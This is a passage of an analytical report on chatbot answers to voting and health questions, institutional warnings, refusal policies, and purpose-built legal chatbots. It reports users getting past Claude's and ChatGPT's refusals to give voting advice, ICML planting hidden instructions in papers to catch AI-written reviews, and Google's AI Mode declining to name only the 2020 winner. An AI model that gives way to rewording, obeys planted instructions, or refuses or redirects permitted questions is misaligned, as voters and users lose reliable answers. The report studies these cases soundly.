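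Anthropic's case is less clear. On 27 February, Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had responded to the same test by saying it would roll out a feature in the coming weeks to provide accurate voting information. Anthropic then added a pop-up that offered to take people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service from the nonprofit Democracy Works. The timing is consistent with the test having prompted the feature, but a company that promises a feature within weeks has probably been working on it already.

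Election officials had a more direct influence on ChatGPT. OpenAI (2024) worked with the National Association of Secretaries of State to have ChatGPT direct Americans who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org. Because the referral was in the product itself, it reached voters who had never heard a warning about chatbots.

Safeguards of this kind can lapse after an election. In 2024, The Decoder reported that even Grok, xAI's chatbot, declined to answer election questions and pointed users to official sources. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported that by June 2026, xAI had no clear election policy and Grok would readily endorse candidates. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its election plans, and the election hub that Perplexity opened in November 2024 was inactive.

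### Google's lists of links

States United recorded that on or around 2 February 2026, midway through its second round of tests, Google's AI began to answer many election questions with only one line of text above a list of links.

| Google's answers to election questions | Written summaries | Lists of links |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 224.5 words | 9 words |
| Average number of links | 3.7 | 9.6 |
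| Mentioned a state election site | 55.6% | 0% |

The last row understates how useful the lists were, because a list has no prose in which to recommend a site and so could not score above zero. The lists that researchers saw when signed out of Google included an average of 1.6 links to state government sites and 4.5 to trusted nonprofits. In many cases the right page was probably among the ten links, but voters had to work out for themselves which one to open, and they got no answer if they opened none.

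Voters also lost explanations that had been correct, since the written summaries in that round contained no factual errors.

States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed. The AI replied that the change would improve accuracy, reduce hallucinations, address publishers' concerns and make AI search easier to monetise. States United treats the last reason as an acknowledgement that Google had a commercial motive, but the reply is poor evidence because the AI may have had no information about the company's reasons. The commercial explanation is also doubtful. If lists of links earned Google more money, it would have a reason to show them for every topic, but spot checks on the same days found written summaries for other subjects.

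A statement from Google would be better evidence, but its main public accounts of its election work don't explain the change. *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, published in September by Google's vice-president for trust and safety (Richardson, 2026), describes new election tools but doesn't mention the lists. In *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*, Google promises direct links to official resources and says that AI features add context "in some instances".

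The most likely explanation is Google's older policy of caution. Google had restricted AI Overviews on elections in 2024, and when Bernard ran a quick test in June 2026, ordinary Google search still left AI out of election results. AI Mode (the chatbot built into Google search) and the Gemini app did answer. In 2025, AI Mode had already returned only ten links when people asked whether Donald Trump showed signs of dementia, Dataconomy reported. Google spokesman Davis Thompson said at the time that AI Overviews and AI Mode do not show an answer to every query, according to dev.ua.

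Google had applied the policy inconsistently, producing summaries about voting in autumn 2025 and again in January. Even after the February change, summaries returned on several days before disappearing again. The ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian research centre, found that nearly half of the political and news searches it examined produced an AI Overview, although Google had suggested it would limit the feature for hard news. There is no good evidence that an outside warning or test prompted the February change.

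### Who won in 2020

Google's redirection caused more trouble a week before the midterms. For American users, AI Mode named Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but redirected questions about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission's official results. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reproduced screenshots in which the questions differed by a single digit. Referring people to an official source is usually harmless, but doing so for only one of these elections implied that its result was in doubt, as Trump has long claimed.

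Public complaints led Google to fix AI Mode's answer about who won the 2020 election. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, traced the first screenshot of the problem to 11:31 on a Tuesday night. Google responded publicly early the next afternoon, and by 6:35 that evening AI Mode was naming Joe Biden again. The company said its systems check answers about recent races against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. It said there had been a "technical gap" for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races.

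Molloy guessed that the check had failed and that AI Mode was designed to redirect users whenever that happened. This would be a reasonable design, but it would not explain why reporters who connected through Canada or Taiwan got a direct answer, and outsiders can't determine whether the guess is right.

Complaints on social media work well for mistakes anyone can recognise. Hardly anyone would notice a wrong registration deadline for one state, so researchers still have to test for errors like that.

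### Answers that come with a referral

Claude.ai shows a banner linking to TurboVote alongside Claude's reply when someone asks about voter registration, polling places, election dates or what is on the ballot. States United recommends this design to other companies because the banner is separate from the generated text. The link therefore works even if the reply is wrong, and it would still appear after a format change like Google's.

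A voter can still ignore the banner and read a wrong reply. Anthropic uses web search to make Claude's replies more current. The company reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that two models searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time when tested on more than 600 questions about the midterms. These rates don't measure whether Claude found the right page. Claude later did badly in independent tests of voting questions.

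In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved towards using official data in their chatbots' answers. On 14 October, Anthropic announced that Claude would soon give state-specific voting answers using data from the nonprofit Democracy Works, and that it would keep the link to TurboVote, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). On 20 October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was drawing on Democracy Works for deadlines, polling places and other requirements, with links to official sources. Google was also using the nonprofit's data. This should reduce errors, because Democracy Works collects its information from election offices and reviews it. But a mistake its reviewers missed could now appear in all three companies' products.

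The evidence that outside pressure produced these changes is weak. Gardner published Claude's poor results on 26 October, after Anthropic's announcement. Mark Warner, a US senator from Virginia, wrote to technology companies in March, before OpenAI and Anthropic published their plans for the midterms. But his letter was about deceptive content such as fake images, so it doesn't explain why the two companies improved their voting information.

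The best design for voters depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If it refuses to answer, voters have to start again elsewhere, and if it gives them a list of links, they have to work out which one to open. An answer with a referral gives them something to use immediately and a way to check it. Refusing was the better choice in 2024, when most of Gemini's answers in one test were inaccurate, but it is much harder to justify for a chatbot that is right nine times in ten.

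Voters also need to be able to read the pages that chatbots refer them to. Gardner reported that only 15 percent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

### Refusals that give way

Chatbots still resist telling people whom to vote for, but not very firmly. The Philadelphia Inquirer described how Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom she should vote for. Claude declined, but when she asked for links to progressive groups and help with strategic voting, it advised her to choose the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Chris Johnson, the voter in Atlanta, got past ChatGPT's initial reluctance by asking it to judge the candidates by their voting history.

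The Dutch regulator wanted companies to block voting advice, but a refusal this weak mainly stops people who accept the first reply. A firmer refusal could also block Taylor's request for voter guides, which are close to what many institutions would like people to consult.

Companies are also under pressure to refuse less. Bernard notes that critics on the American right accuse them of building models biased against conservatives. Bernard also notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias, both mark a model down for declining to discuss certain political topics. An institution that asks for more refusals is therefore asking for behaviour that lowers a model's score on these tests.

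### Licensed advice and ChatGPT Health

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI updated its usage policies to bar people from using ChatGPT for "tailored advice that requires a license", including legal and medical advice, unless a suitably licensed person is involved. In January 2026, however, it launched ChatGPT Health.

In *Using AI for legal advice*, the law firm Slee Blackwell interprets the rule as an attempt to avoid responsibility after a series of well-publicised legal errors. This is plausible, but it is one firm's inference. OpenAI replied that its terms had not changed in substance and that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice, but would still help people understand legal information.

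The rule restricts what users may do with ChatGPT, which is different from training the model to refuse. Someone can break the rule by asking whether to stop taking a medicine, and may still get an answer. The rule may help OpenAI in court more than it protects the person asking.

It is also hard to reconcile with ChatGPT Health, the product that followed. When researchers described a patient's symptoms to ChatGPT Health, it recommended how soon the patient should see a doctor. OpenAI can argue that the product gives information and leaves decisions to doctors, but advice fitted to one person's symptoms is difficult to call general information. The launch suggests that OpenAI wants to serve people with health questions while limiting its liability for the answers.

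Google has been less cautious about health than about elections. EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries* cites December 2025 data in which 89 percent of healthcare search terms produced an AI Overview. The severity of the potential harm cannot alone explain the difference, because a wrong answer about a medicine can do more harm than one about a primary election. Google may want to avoid political controversy. It may also matter that Google can send voters to an official page, while many health questions have no equivalent.

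### Lawsuits over medical answers

On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, the Florida man who alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for a blood clot, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?*, a physician's essay in Doximity's Op-Med, reports that the suit accuses them of the unauthorised practice of medicine. In October, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication sued for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT had given her dangerous and inaccurate advice. No court has yet upheld either set of claims.

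Tanatarova lists a third case with these two, an October lawsuit against OpenAI by Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird. Bird accuses the company of deceiving Iowans and harming children, so her case appears to be more about consumer protection than medical advice.

All three suits came after both the October 2025 rule and the launch of ChatGPT Health, so they cannot have caused either. Their effect on later products is still unknown. A law could create more lasting pressure than a single lawsuit. Utah's draft bill would settle who is liable for AI errors and require patients to be told when certain AI systems are involved in their care. Tanatarova describes the draft as covering AI in medical care, so it may not apply to someone who asks ChatGPT a question at home.

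Legal risk pushes companies towards withholding medical answers. A patient who follows a harmful answer can sue the company, but one who gets no answer and waits too long will find it much harder to blame the chatbot, and may never know that an answer would have helped. The physician writing for Doximity says publicity is similarly uneven, because harm from a chatbot's advice becomes news but nobody hears about it when a chatbot helps someone recognise a stroke in time.

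A company worried about lawsuits could refuse all medical questions, answer only doctors, or attach a warning to every answer. The physician objects to all three options and thinks the first is unlikely. Refusing everyone would take away a tool that many patients and doctors use well. If only doctors had access, friends and relatives would ask them to look things up. Hospital record systems already show so many alerts that staff click past the important ones. If every chatbot answer carried the same warning, whether the question was about an ingrown toenail or a heart attack, users would also learn to ignore it. AlgorithmWatch similarly concluded that general reminders to check information do little for people who came to a chatbot for an easy answer.

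### Where people go after a refusal

Someone whose chatbot refuses to answer may go to the official source or try another chatbot. If only the less careful chatbots answer, refusals can leave more people misinformed.

In the October 2026 test, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated on about one voting question in ten and Copilot on one in four. Suppose 100 people ask ChatGPT how to vote, and assume for illustration that an official site would give 1 percent of them a bad answer. If ChatGPT answers, about 10 people get a bad answer. If it refuses and everyone goes to the official site, one person does. But if half of them ask Copilot instead, about 13 do. Once more than 37.5 percent switch to Copilot, a refusal leaves more people with bad answers than a reply would. This calculation doesn't count people who give up looking.

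None of the tests described here followed real users after a refusal, so the true share is unknown. It is probably lower when the refusal links directly to the right official page.

Referring chatbot users to a search engine may not get them more reliable answers. Microsoft sent Copilot users to Bing in 2024 because it considered search more authoritative. In 2026, NPR tested how products handled foreign propaganda. Chatbots failed less often than search results did, and the AI summaries above those results failed to challenge false stories more often than the results themselves. This comparison may not hold for voting logistics, because questions about propaganda are harder than questions about polling hours.

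## Whether warnings change what people do

An institution's warning works only on people who hear it and act on it, while everyone who uses a chatbot encounters its refusals and referrals. None of the institutions described so far appears to have counted the people who heard and followed its warning. A search found no studies that measured how an institution's own warning changed chatbot use.

The available figures don't measure whether warnings change what people do. AlgoSoc's Dutch survey measured only intentions. American surveys count the voters and patients who use chatbots but don't record which of them had heard a warning. The databases of invented citations leave out litigants who read a court's guidance and then wrote without AI.

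### Why rising use proves little

Chatbot use grew in the United States while institutions advised against it, and Dutch voters used AI voting aids more. These increases don't show that the warnings failed, because use might have risen faster without them, and nobody can observe how much it would have risen. Suppose 10 percent of voters ask a chatbot at one election and 20 percent at the next, after a warning. If 24 percent would have asked without the warning, it kept 4 percent of voters from asking, even though use doubled.

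School phone bans raise the same difficulty. *A year later what teens tell us about school cellphone bans* (Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff, 2026) reports that American teenagers' phone use at school rose during the 2025–26 school year, although nearly all schools had some kind of ban. But it rose least in the schools with the strictest policies. The strict bans may have slowed the rise, or those schools may have differed from others in some other way that slowed it.

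An election office could find out whether its own warning works by mailing it to a random half of its households, then checking the electoral roll to see whether more people in that half registered on time. The office would need a great many households, because even a successful warning prevents only a few missed deadlines per thousand people. But it would learn whether the warning helped voters without relying on them to admit what they had asked a chatbot.

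### Rules that researchers could check

Chatbot use at work and in education is easier to study, partly because researchers can examine what people hand in. For *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid 720 online workers to summarise medical abstracts and asked some of them not to use a language model. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), Kim, Deng and colleagues compared two policies for peer reviewers at ICML, a large machine learning conference. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* reports a survey of 3,801 American students in October 2025, and Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI’s growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026) gives the survey's figures for schools with different rules.

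| Source | What it measures | Milder rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Estimated share of summaries written with AI | No request: 27.6% | Direct request not to use it: 24.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Reviews flagged as wholly or partly AI-written | Limited use allowed: 64.6% | Ban: 51.8% |
| Route Fifty | Students who use AI at least weekly | School discourages it: 48% | School prohibits it: 27% |

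The ICML figures are the strongest evidence because the conference randomly assigned one of two policies to each of 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either. One policy banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper. The experiment therefore compared abstention with conditional permission, although both policies were binding rules rather than advice.

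Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used on court complaints. The ban reduced the share of flagged reviews by about a fifth. Pangram makes mistakes, but it should do so in both groups, so the difference is good evidence that the ban changed what some reviewers did. About half of the reviews written under the ban still appeared to involve AI.

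An anonymous survey taken after reviewing ended suggested much better compliance. Among reviewers under the ban, 22.5 percent said they had used a language model, compared with 91.5 percent under the permissive policy. That would mean the ban deterred about three-quarters of likely users. The survey covers uses that leave no trace in a review, such as asking a model to explain a paper. But it depends on honest answers, and many respondents had chosen their policy. Those who chose the ban presumably use AI less anyway.

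Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used AI, 61.7 percent mentioned complying with the policy. Those who broke the policy mostly blamed their workload, time pressure or uncertainty about what it allowed.

ICML could also punish people. It hid instructions in the papers under review that would make a language model insert telltale phrases into a review, caught 398 reviewers this way, and rejected 497 papers those reviewers had submitted. A health ministry can't punish patients like this, so its advice may deter fewer people than ICML's ban did. But a voter has a better reason to comply than a reviewer does, because a voter who ignores a warning risks their own vote, while a reviewer who breaks the ban saves time and mostly puts other people's papers at risk.

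A rule may not be useful even if people follow it. Papers reviewed under the two ICML policies received almost the same scores, and the conference accepted 27.0 percent of one group and 26.5 percent of the other.

A polite request may achieve little. Among the crowd workers, the fall in estimated chatbot use from 27.6 to 24.0 percent after a direct request could be chance, since each version of the task had only about 80 workers. A gentler request, to summarise the abstract "in your own words", had no detectable effect. When Veselovsky and colleagues made the direct request and also showed the text as an image that workers couldn't copy, the estimate fell to 15.9 percent. The chatbots available to those workers are now three years old, and current ones read images easily.

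The student figures show the largest difference, but it is only an association. If 57 percent of all students use AI weekly, the rate among those whose schools neither discourage nor prohibit it must be about 72 percent. Some of the gap probably reflects what students study, since those in business and technology use AI most, and most of them say their schools encourage it. Still, school policies were the second most common reason students gave for rarely or never using AI, after ethical concerns.

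### What people admit

Asking people not to use AI may change what they admit more than what they do. In a study by Veselovsky and colleagues, among workers who faced no practical obstacle to using ChatGPT, 15.8 percent of those who received no request said they had used it, compared with 3.0 percent of those whom the researchers had directly asked not to. Detected use differed little between the two groups. The groups were small, and when the researchers disabled copying and pasting, admitted use was higher among workers who had received the direct request. Even so, an institution that warns the public against chatbots and then asks people whether they use them should expect some users to deny it.

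Employees commonly hide their use of AI at work. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and more than half had hidden their use and presented AI output as their own. In interviews for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), five of eight blind or low-vision software professionals whose companies disallowed AI described using it secretly. Eight people are far too few to establish a general rate, but they used the tools because they depended on them to work as fast as their colleagues, so obeying the ban would have put them at a greater disadvantage than most employees.

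Even blocking a chatbot does not remove the demand for it. After Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, Italians searched Google more for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They also made more use of Tor, a network that can get round a block. The searches do not show how many people got back to ChatGPT.

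### Warnings beside the chatbot

Several experiments have tested warnings that people see while using a chatbot. They measure trust and influence, and provide little evidence on whether warnings stop people from using chatbots. The test conditions also make a warning more likely to work, because participants read it during the chat, whereas a voter may have heard an official's advice weeks earlier.

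*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48 percent (plausible range 37 to 60 percent). In absolute terms the effect was modest, about two points on a 100-point scale. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, so a two-point reduction is closer to a quarter than a half. The percentage estimate is probably higher because the shifts without a warning varied so much between topics and studies.

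This result supports part of the Dutch regulator's approach. People who know that a chatbot may steer them seem to resist it somewhat better. But the chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade people, whereas the Dutch regulator did not claim that companies were steering voters on purpose.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" made no detectable difference. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong reduced trust and made people slightly less willing to use it again for similar questions. A randomly chosen person from a warned group would be less willing than a randomly chosen person from the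 group with no banner about 53 or 54 percent of the time.

No banner reliably changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or whether they meant to repair the relationship. The title slightly overstates this finding by concluding that the labels did not affect the chatbot's influence, because the results do not rule out a small effect on people's belief that they were in the right. But there was no sign of an effect close to the halving that Orchinik and Rand report. People may find it easier to discount an argument about housing policy than an assurance that they behaved well.

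Smaller studies also suggest that people can become more aware of risks without changing their behaviour. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool to use for two weeks, which flagged possible problems in chatbot replies. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily change how they used chatbots. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) found no significant effect from moving a disclaimer or making it bolder. One participant felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The study had 52 participants, so its results are only suggestive.

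Many people also already get the advice to see a professional from the chatbot itself. According to *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models recommended consulting a professional in 95 percent of their answers to mental health cases written from the viewpoint of a patient or caregiver. A health ministry that tells the same users to see a professional is repeating advice they have probably read many times, so it would add more by giving them a number to call.

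### The case for telling people not to ask

The best argument for advising people not to use chatbots is that some mistakes can't be undone. A voter who misses a registration deadline may have to wait years to vote, and a patient who stays at home with a severe asthma attack may die. If an official page or an ambulance service is available, the person gains little by consulting a chatbot first and could lose a great deal.

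Such advice is also short, so people can probably remember "don't ask a chatbot when to register" more easily than a list of precautions, although none of these experiments tested that. Conditional advice protects people only if they meet its conditions, such as checking the chatbot's answer elsewhere. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, nearly a third of participants never checked an answer on an ordinary website, even though they were offered a bonus for correct answers.

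An institution can't test every chatbot. In the October 2026 voting test, error rates were several times higher for some chatbots than for others, and companies replace their models every few months. An official who says that chatbots are fine to use with care may seem to vouch for a product that nobody in the office has tried. Alaska's court system abandoned its list of safer and riskier uses partly because sample prompts looked like endorsements.

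Danish data suggest that an institution's approval can affect whether people use chatbots. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). About 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 76 percent where the employer encouraged their use but provided no tools or training. Employers who encourage chatbots may have keener staff to begin with, and encouragement is much stronger than conditional permission. Still, it is reasonable to worry that some people will take advice to use chatbots carefully as simple approval to use them.

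The ICML survey provides some evidence for a ban over conditional advice. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent of reviewers admitted at least one use that it prohibited, such as having a model identify a paper's weaknesses. Under the ban, at most 22.5 percent admitted such a use, since only 22.5 percent admitted using a model at all. Some reviewers had predicted that any permitted use would gradually expand. Others replied that unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". The comparison between the two policies is suggestive at best, because many reviewers had chosen their policy.

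Some of these arguments support abstention more strongly than others. An institution can tell people to check a deadline on an official site without testing any chatbots, because that advice works for every chatbot and every version. The argument that people will not check is much stronger. When a fact is on a single official page, the chatbot also adds an unnecessary step, since anyone willing to check the answer there could have started there. But a chatbot may help a tenant who doesn't understand an eviction notice work out what to look up.

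### The case for teaching safer use

Harm reduction is a public health approach that tries to make a risky activity safer without requiring people to stop. Needle exchanges for people who inject drugs are the standard example. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) apply the approach to medicine in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*. They argue that prohibition alone is "likely impractical and risks driving usage underground", where no institution can make it safer.

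In one of their hypothetical cases, a specialist puzzled by a rare illness pastes details of the patient into a public chatbot on a personal phone, against the hospital's policy. The hospital would remove much of the reason for doing this if it provided a secure tool and taught its staff to check the output. Moëll and Sand Aronsson similarly advise patients to verify what a chatbot tells them.

The evidence of secret use at work supports their worry that discouraging chatbot use leads people to hide it, at least where they fear punishment. Patients face no penalty for ignoring a public warning, so they have less reason to hide their use. But a patient who has heard that sensible people don't ask chatbots may be too embarrassed to mention using one, and the doctor then can't correct any bad advice it gave.

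In the blog post *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, Michael Rowe also objects that critics hold chatbots to a stricter standard than doctors. He puts diagnostic error in primary care at 10 to 15 percent and points out that nobody warns people away from GPs for that reason. He argues that for patients who turn to AI because of long waits, the alternative is no access at all. This is a good objection to warnings that treat every error as disqualifying, but a weaker one to warnings aimed at people who could see a doctor tomorrow.

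Rowe also cites the finding that a fifth of Britons who used a chatbot for health advice decided against a consultation because of what it told them. He takes this as evidence that better guidance would help where more warnings would not. The figure can't show that, because nobody gave those people better guidance. It would equally support a narrow warning against letting a chatbot talk people out of seeking care.

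Harm reduction for chatbots also has an evidence problem. Needle exchanges hand out clean needles, which work, but nobody has shown that a short lesson makes people safer with chatbots. Puppart and Aru, whom Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. The coaching chatbot in Bink and colleagues' trial did not significantly improve people's answers either. Orchinik and Rand's warning did help people resist persuasion, so some teaching works for some purposes. The Fitbit study got better results without training users, by having the chatbot interview them.

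### The comparison with abstinence education

Rowe calls the current warnings "abstinence messaging", a term that recalls abstinence-only sex education, which tells teenagers to wait and leaves out or plays down contraception. He writes that such messaging "always fails" but offers no evidence for "always". The ICML ban is a counterexample because it measurably reduced AI use, even though many reviewers ignored it.

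The comparison with sex education that leaves out contraception fits best where people have a strong need and no other way to meet it. A patient with a 12-day wait for an appointment will still want an answer after reading a ministry's warning, and will use the chatbot anyway. If the warning doesn't cover emergency symptoms or how to describe an illness fully, the patient will know no more about how to use the chatbot safely.

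The comparison with telling teenagers to wait doesn't fit a voter who wants a registration date. The teenager has to give something up, while the voter can get the date from the county clerk's website instead. People who followed the Dutch regulator's warning could likewise still use StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

Two other differences limit what anyone could infer from the results of sex education programmes. A course takes up hours of lessons, while a warning may be one sentence in a news report, so their effects on behaviour could differ greatly. Advice to avoid chatbots can also be right one year and wrong the next because of a new model, which has no real parallel in sex education. The analogy can't show how many people will ignore the advice, but it is a good reminder to ask what happens to those who do.

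### What a better warning would contain

Since nobody has tested these warnings directly, the suggestions here are inferences from the neighbouring evidence.

Whether following a warning helps people depends on what they use in place of the chatbot, so the warning should name a substitute they can use at once and give its web address or telephone number. An institution with no substitute to offer should consider giving advice on safer use instead.

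A warning's scope should be narrow enough for people to tell whether a question falls within it. One reason ICML reviewers gave for breaking the rules was that they were unsure what the rules covered. "Registration deadlines" is clear, but "legal advice", the term in the Queensland Law Society's campaign, is not.

Giving a reason may make a warning more persuasive. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, simply stating that the chatbot was AI had no effect, while banners that described a specific fault at least reduced trust. A reason also lets readers judge whether the warning applies to them. For example, a voter who learns that chatbots can confuse counties with the same name can add the state to the question.

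A warning based on a chatbot's high error rate needs a date for retesting the chatbot. The passages that news reports quoted from New York's 2024 alert included no such date. The institution should recheck a warning about confidentiality when the law or a company's privacy terms change.

A county clerk could say all of this in three sentences: "Find your registration deadline on our website, not by asking a chatbot. Some chatbots gave wrong dates when we tested them in October. We will test them again before the next election." The clerk would have to print the web address underneath and run the tests.

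## What chatbots built for one domain would change

County clerks can test chatbots and warn voters about the bad ones, but only a chatbot's developers can correct it. Domain-specific alignment means making a model behave as a particular field requires. It has five parts, each aimed at a different kind of failure.

| Part | Failure it addresses | Example from voting |
|---|---|---|
| Training on what the field counts as a good answer | Correct answers that leave out something important | Mentioning which identity documents the voter needs |
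| Instructions to ask for missing facts | Answers that fit someone else's situation | Asking which state the voter lives in |
| Live connection to official data | Outdated facts | Reading the deadline from the election office's records |
| Rules for when to refer or refuse | Answers to questions the chatbot can't settle | Sending the voter to the state's polling place lookup |
| Tests written by practitioners | Failures that developers didn't think to look for | Using questions that clerks hear every week |

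The June 2026 test by de la Fuente and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each part could help voters. Official data would fix most of the outdated answers and probably many of the inaccurate ones. It would help less with the incomplete answers, which outnumbered the other two kinds combined, because a model can look up the right date and still leave out the identity documents.

The researchers had turned on web search for these models, yet DeepSeek's model still based 20 percent of its English answers on past elections. Web search can return outdated pages, so it is a poor substitute for a direct connection to the election office's records.

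Someone also has to write down what a good answer contains before a developer can train a model to give one. De la Fuente and colleagues did this for each question in their test, listing the basic fact along with the deadlines, procedures, exceptions and expected changes in the law. They marked an answer inaccurate if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic. A developer could train a model on lists like these but would then need new questions to test it.

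### A voter in Harrison County

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot for the registration deadline in Harrison County. A generic answer would give a date and add that the voter can register online or at the county clerk's office. As Warner pointed out, several states have a Harrison County, so the voter couldn't tell which state's deadline this was.

A chatbot built for elections would first ask which state the voter lives in, then look up the current registration deadline in that state's own data. Its answer might read: "In West Virginia, you must register by (date) to vote in the next election. I checked the secretary of state's website today, and you can register here: (link). I can't see whether you are already registered or whether a form you mailed has arrived. The Harrison County clerk can tell you."

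The question keeps the chatbot from confusing one state with another, and the lookup keeps it from giving an outdated date. The last two sentences come from training on what election officials consider a complete answer, and from a rule about when to refer people to the clerk. If the lookup failed, another rule would require the chatbot to say that it couldn't get the date and give the link, instead of supplying a date it had learned in training.

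Many tests would not reward a chatbot for asking for missing details. De la Fuente and colleagues, for example, submitted each question once and graded the first reply. If a question had left out the state, a chatbot that asked for it would have appeared not to answer. Testers who want chatbots to ask good questions have to include some vague requests and let the conversation continue.

### A patient with a headache

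Official data helps patients less, because no website lists the cause of a particular person's headache. Suppose someone writes that they have a terrible headache and that light hurts their eyes, and asks what to take. They don't mention that the pain came on within seconds, because they don't know it matters. A generic chatbot may suggest a dark room and painkillers, as GPT-4o did in the Oxford trial.

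A chatbot aligned for health would first ask whether the pain began suddenly, whether it is the worst the person has ever had, and whether their neck is stiff. If any answer were yes, it would stop asking questions and tell them to get emergency care. If every answer were no, it could suggest a painkiller, but it would add that it can't rule out a serious cause from a description. It would also list the symptoms for which the person should go to hospital, and it would give the same list to someone who ignored the questions.

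Lin likewise concludes that chatbots must get much better at asking for information that patients don't realise is relevant. But questions about danger signs can cause false alarms. ChatGPT Health was already too cautious in 65 percent of non-urgent cases, even though it missed some emergencies. A developer who only made it more cautious would send more people with migraines to emergency departments. Doctors have to help decide how many unnecessary visits are acceptable for each bleed caught in time, because that number depends on what hospitals can handle.

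### Alaska's probate chatbot

The Alaska Court System has tried most of the five parts with its own chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. The court system expected to finish AVA in three months, but NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) reported in early January that the work had taken well over a year and three months. The court released AVA that month, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

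Invented answers caused some of the delay. AVA was supposed to use only the court's own material, but every model the team tried sometimes went beyond it. When testers asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Telling a model to use only approved sources evidently does not guarantee that it will.

Early versions also offered condolences, which the team removed after testers said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss. Developers might not have foreseen this problem without user testing.

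AVA also asks for missing facts. If someone asks whether they need to go to court, AVA asks about the type of probate case and the value of the estate, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*.

Court staff wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car, and graded each answer. LawDroid, the company that built AVA, made corrections. Repeating the full test took too long because people had to review every answer, so the team cut it to 16 questions, or 15 according to Court Leader's Advantage. The shorter test included questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that people were likely to ask often.

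The court system does not appear to have published a score for either version of the test, so outsiders don't know how accurate AVA is. A chatbot that answers all 16 questions on the short test correctly could still be wrong on up to about one similar question in six, whereas a perfect score on all 91 would lower that limit to about one in thirty. The short test is more useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old mistake than for measuring accuracy.

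Marz, the court system's administrative director, had hoped AVA could do what the court's human helpers do, but she told NBC News that the team had lowered its goals because of inaccurate and incomplete answers. The Alaska Court System has in effect put conditional advice inside the product. Its *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page warns that AVA "may make mistakes" and tells users to check each answer against the court pages linked below it. AVA won't give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case, or review a form they have filled in.

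A similar project in British Columbia did publish figures. The People's Law School, a nonprofit, built the chatbot Beagle+ for everyday legal problems. Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that Beagle+ was 70 percent accurate with GPT-3.5 and 90 percent with GPT-4, then reached 99 percent after the team improved the retrieval of sources, filtered the answers and added legal review. The newer model therefore cut errors from 30 to 10 percent, and the domain-specific work cut them to 1 percent. For example, the team corrected the chatbot's false claim that private car sales are always final, a common misconception in the province. These are the developers' own results, and the 99 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions were tested or how hard they were. Today's models would also start well above 90 percent on many such questions, so the domain-specific work would have fewer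 errors to fix.

Most of the cost of such a project is staff time. NBC News reported that 20 questions to AVA cost about 11 cents under one setup. But *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) describes an Alaskan team of five or six people and reports that an initial project commonly takes about 30 percent of each member's time. Over 15 months, that would be roughly two years of full-time work by one person to build a chatbot that covers one kind of case in one state.

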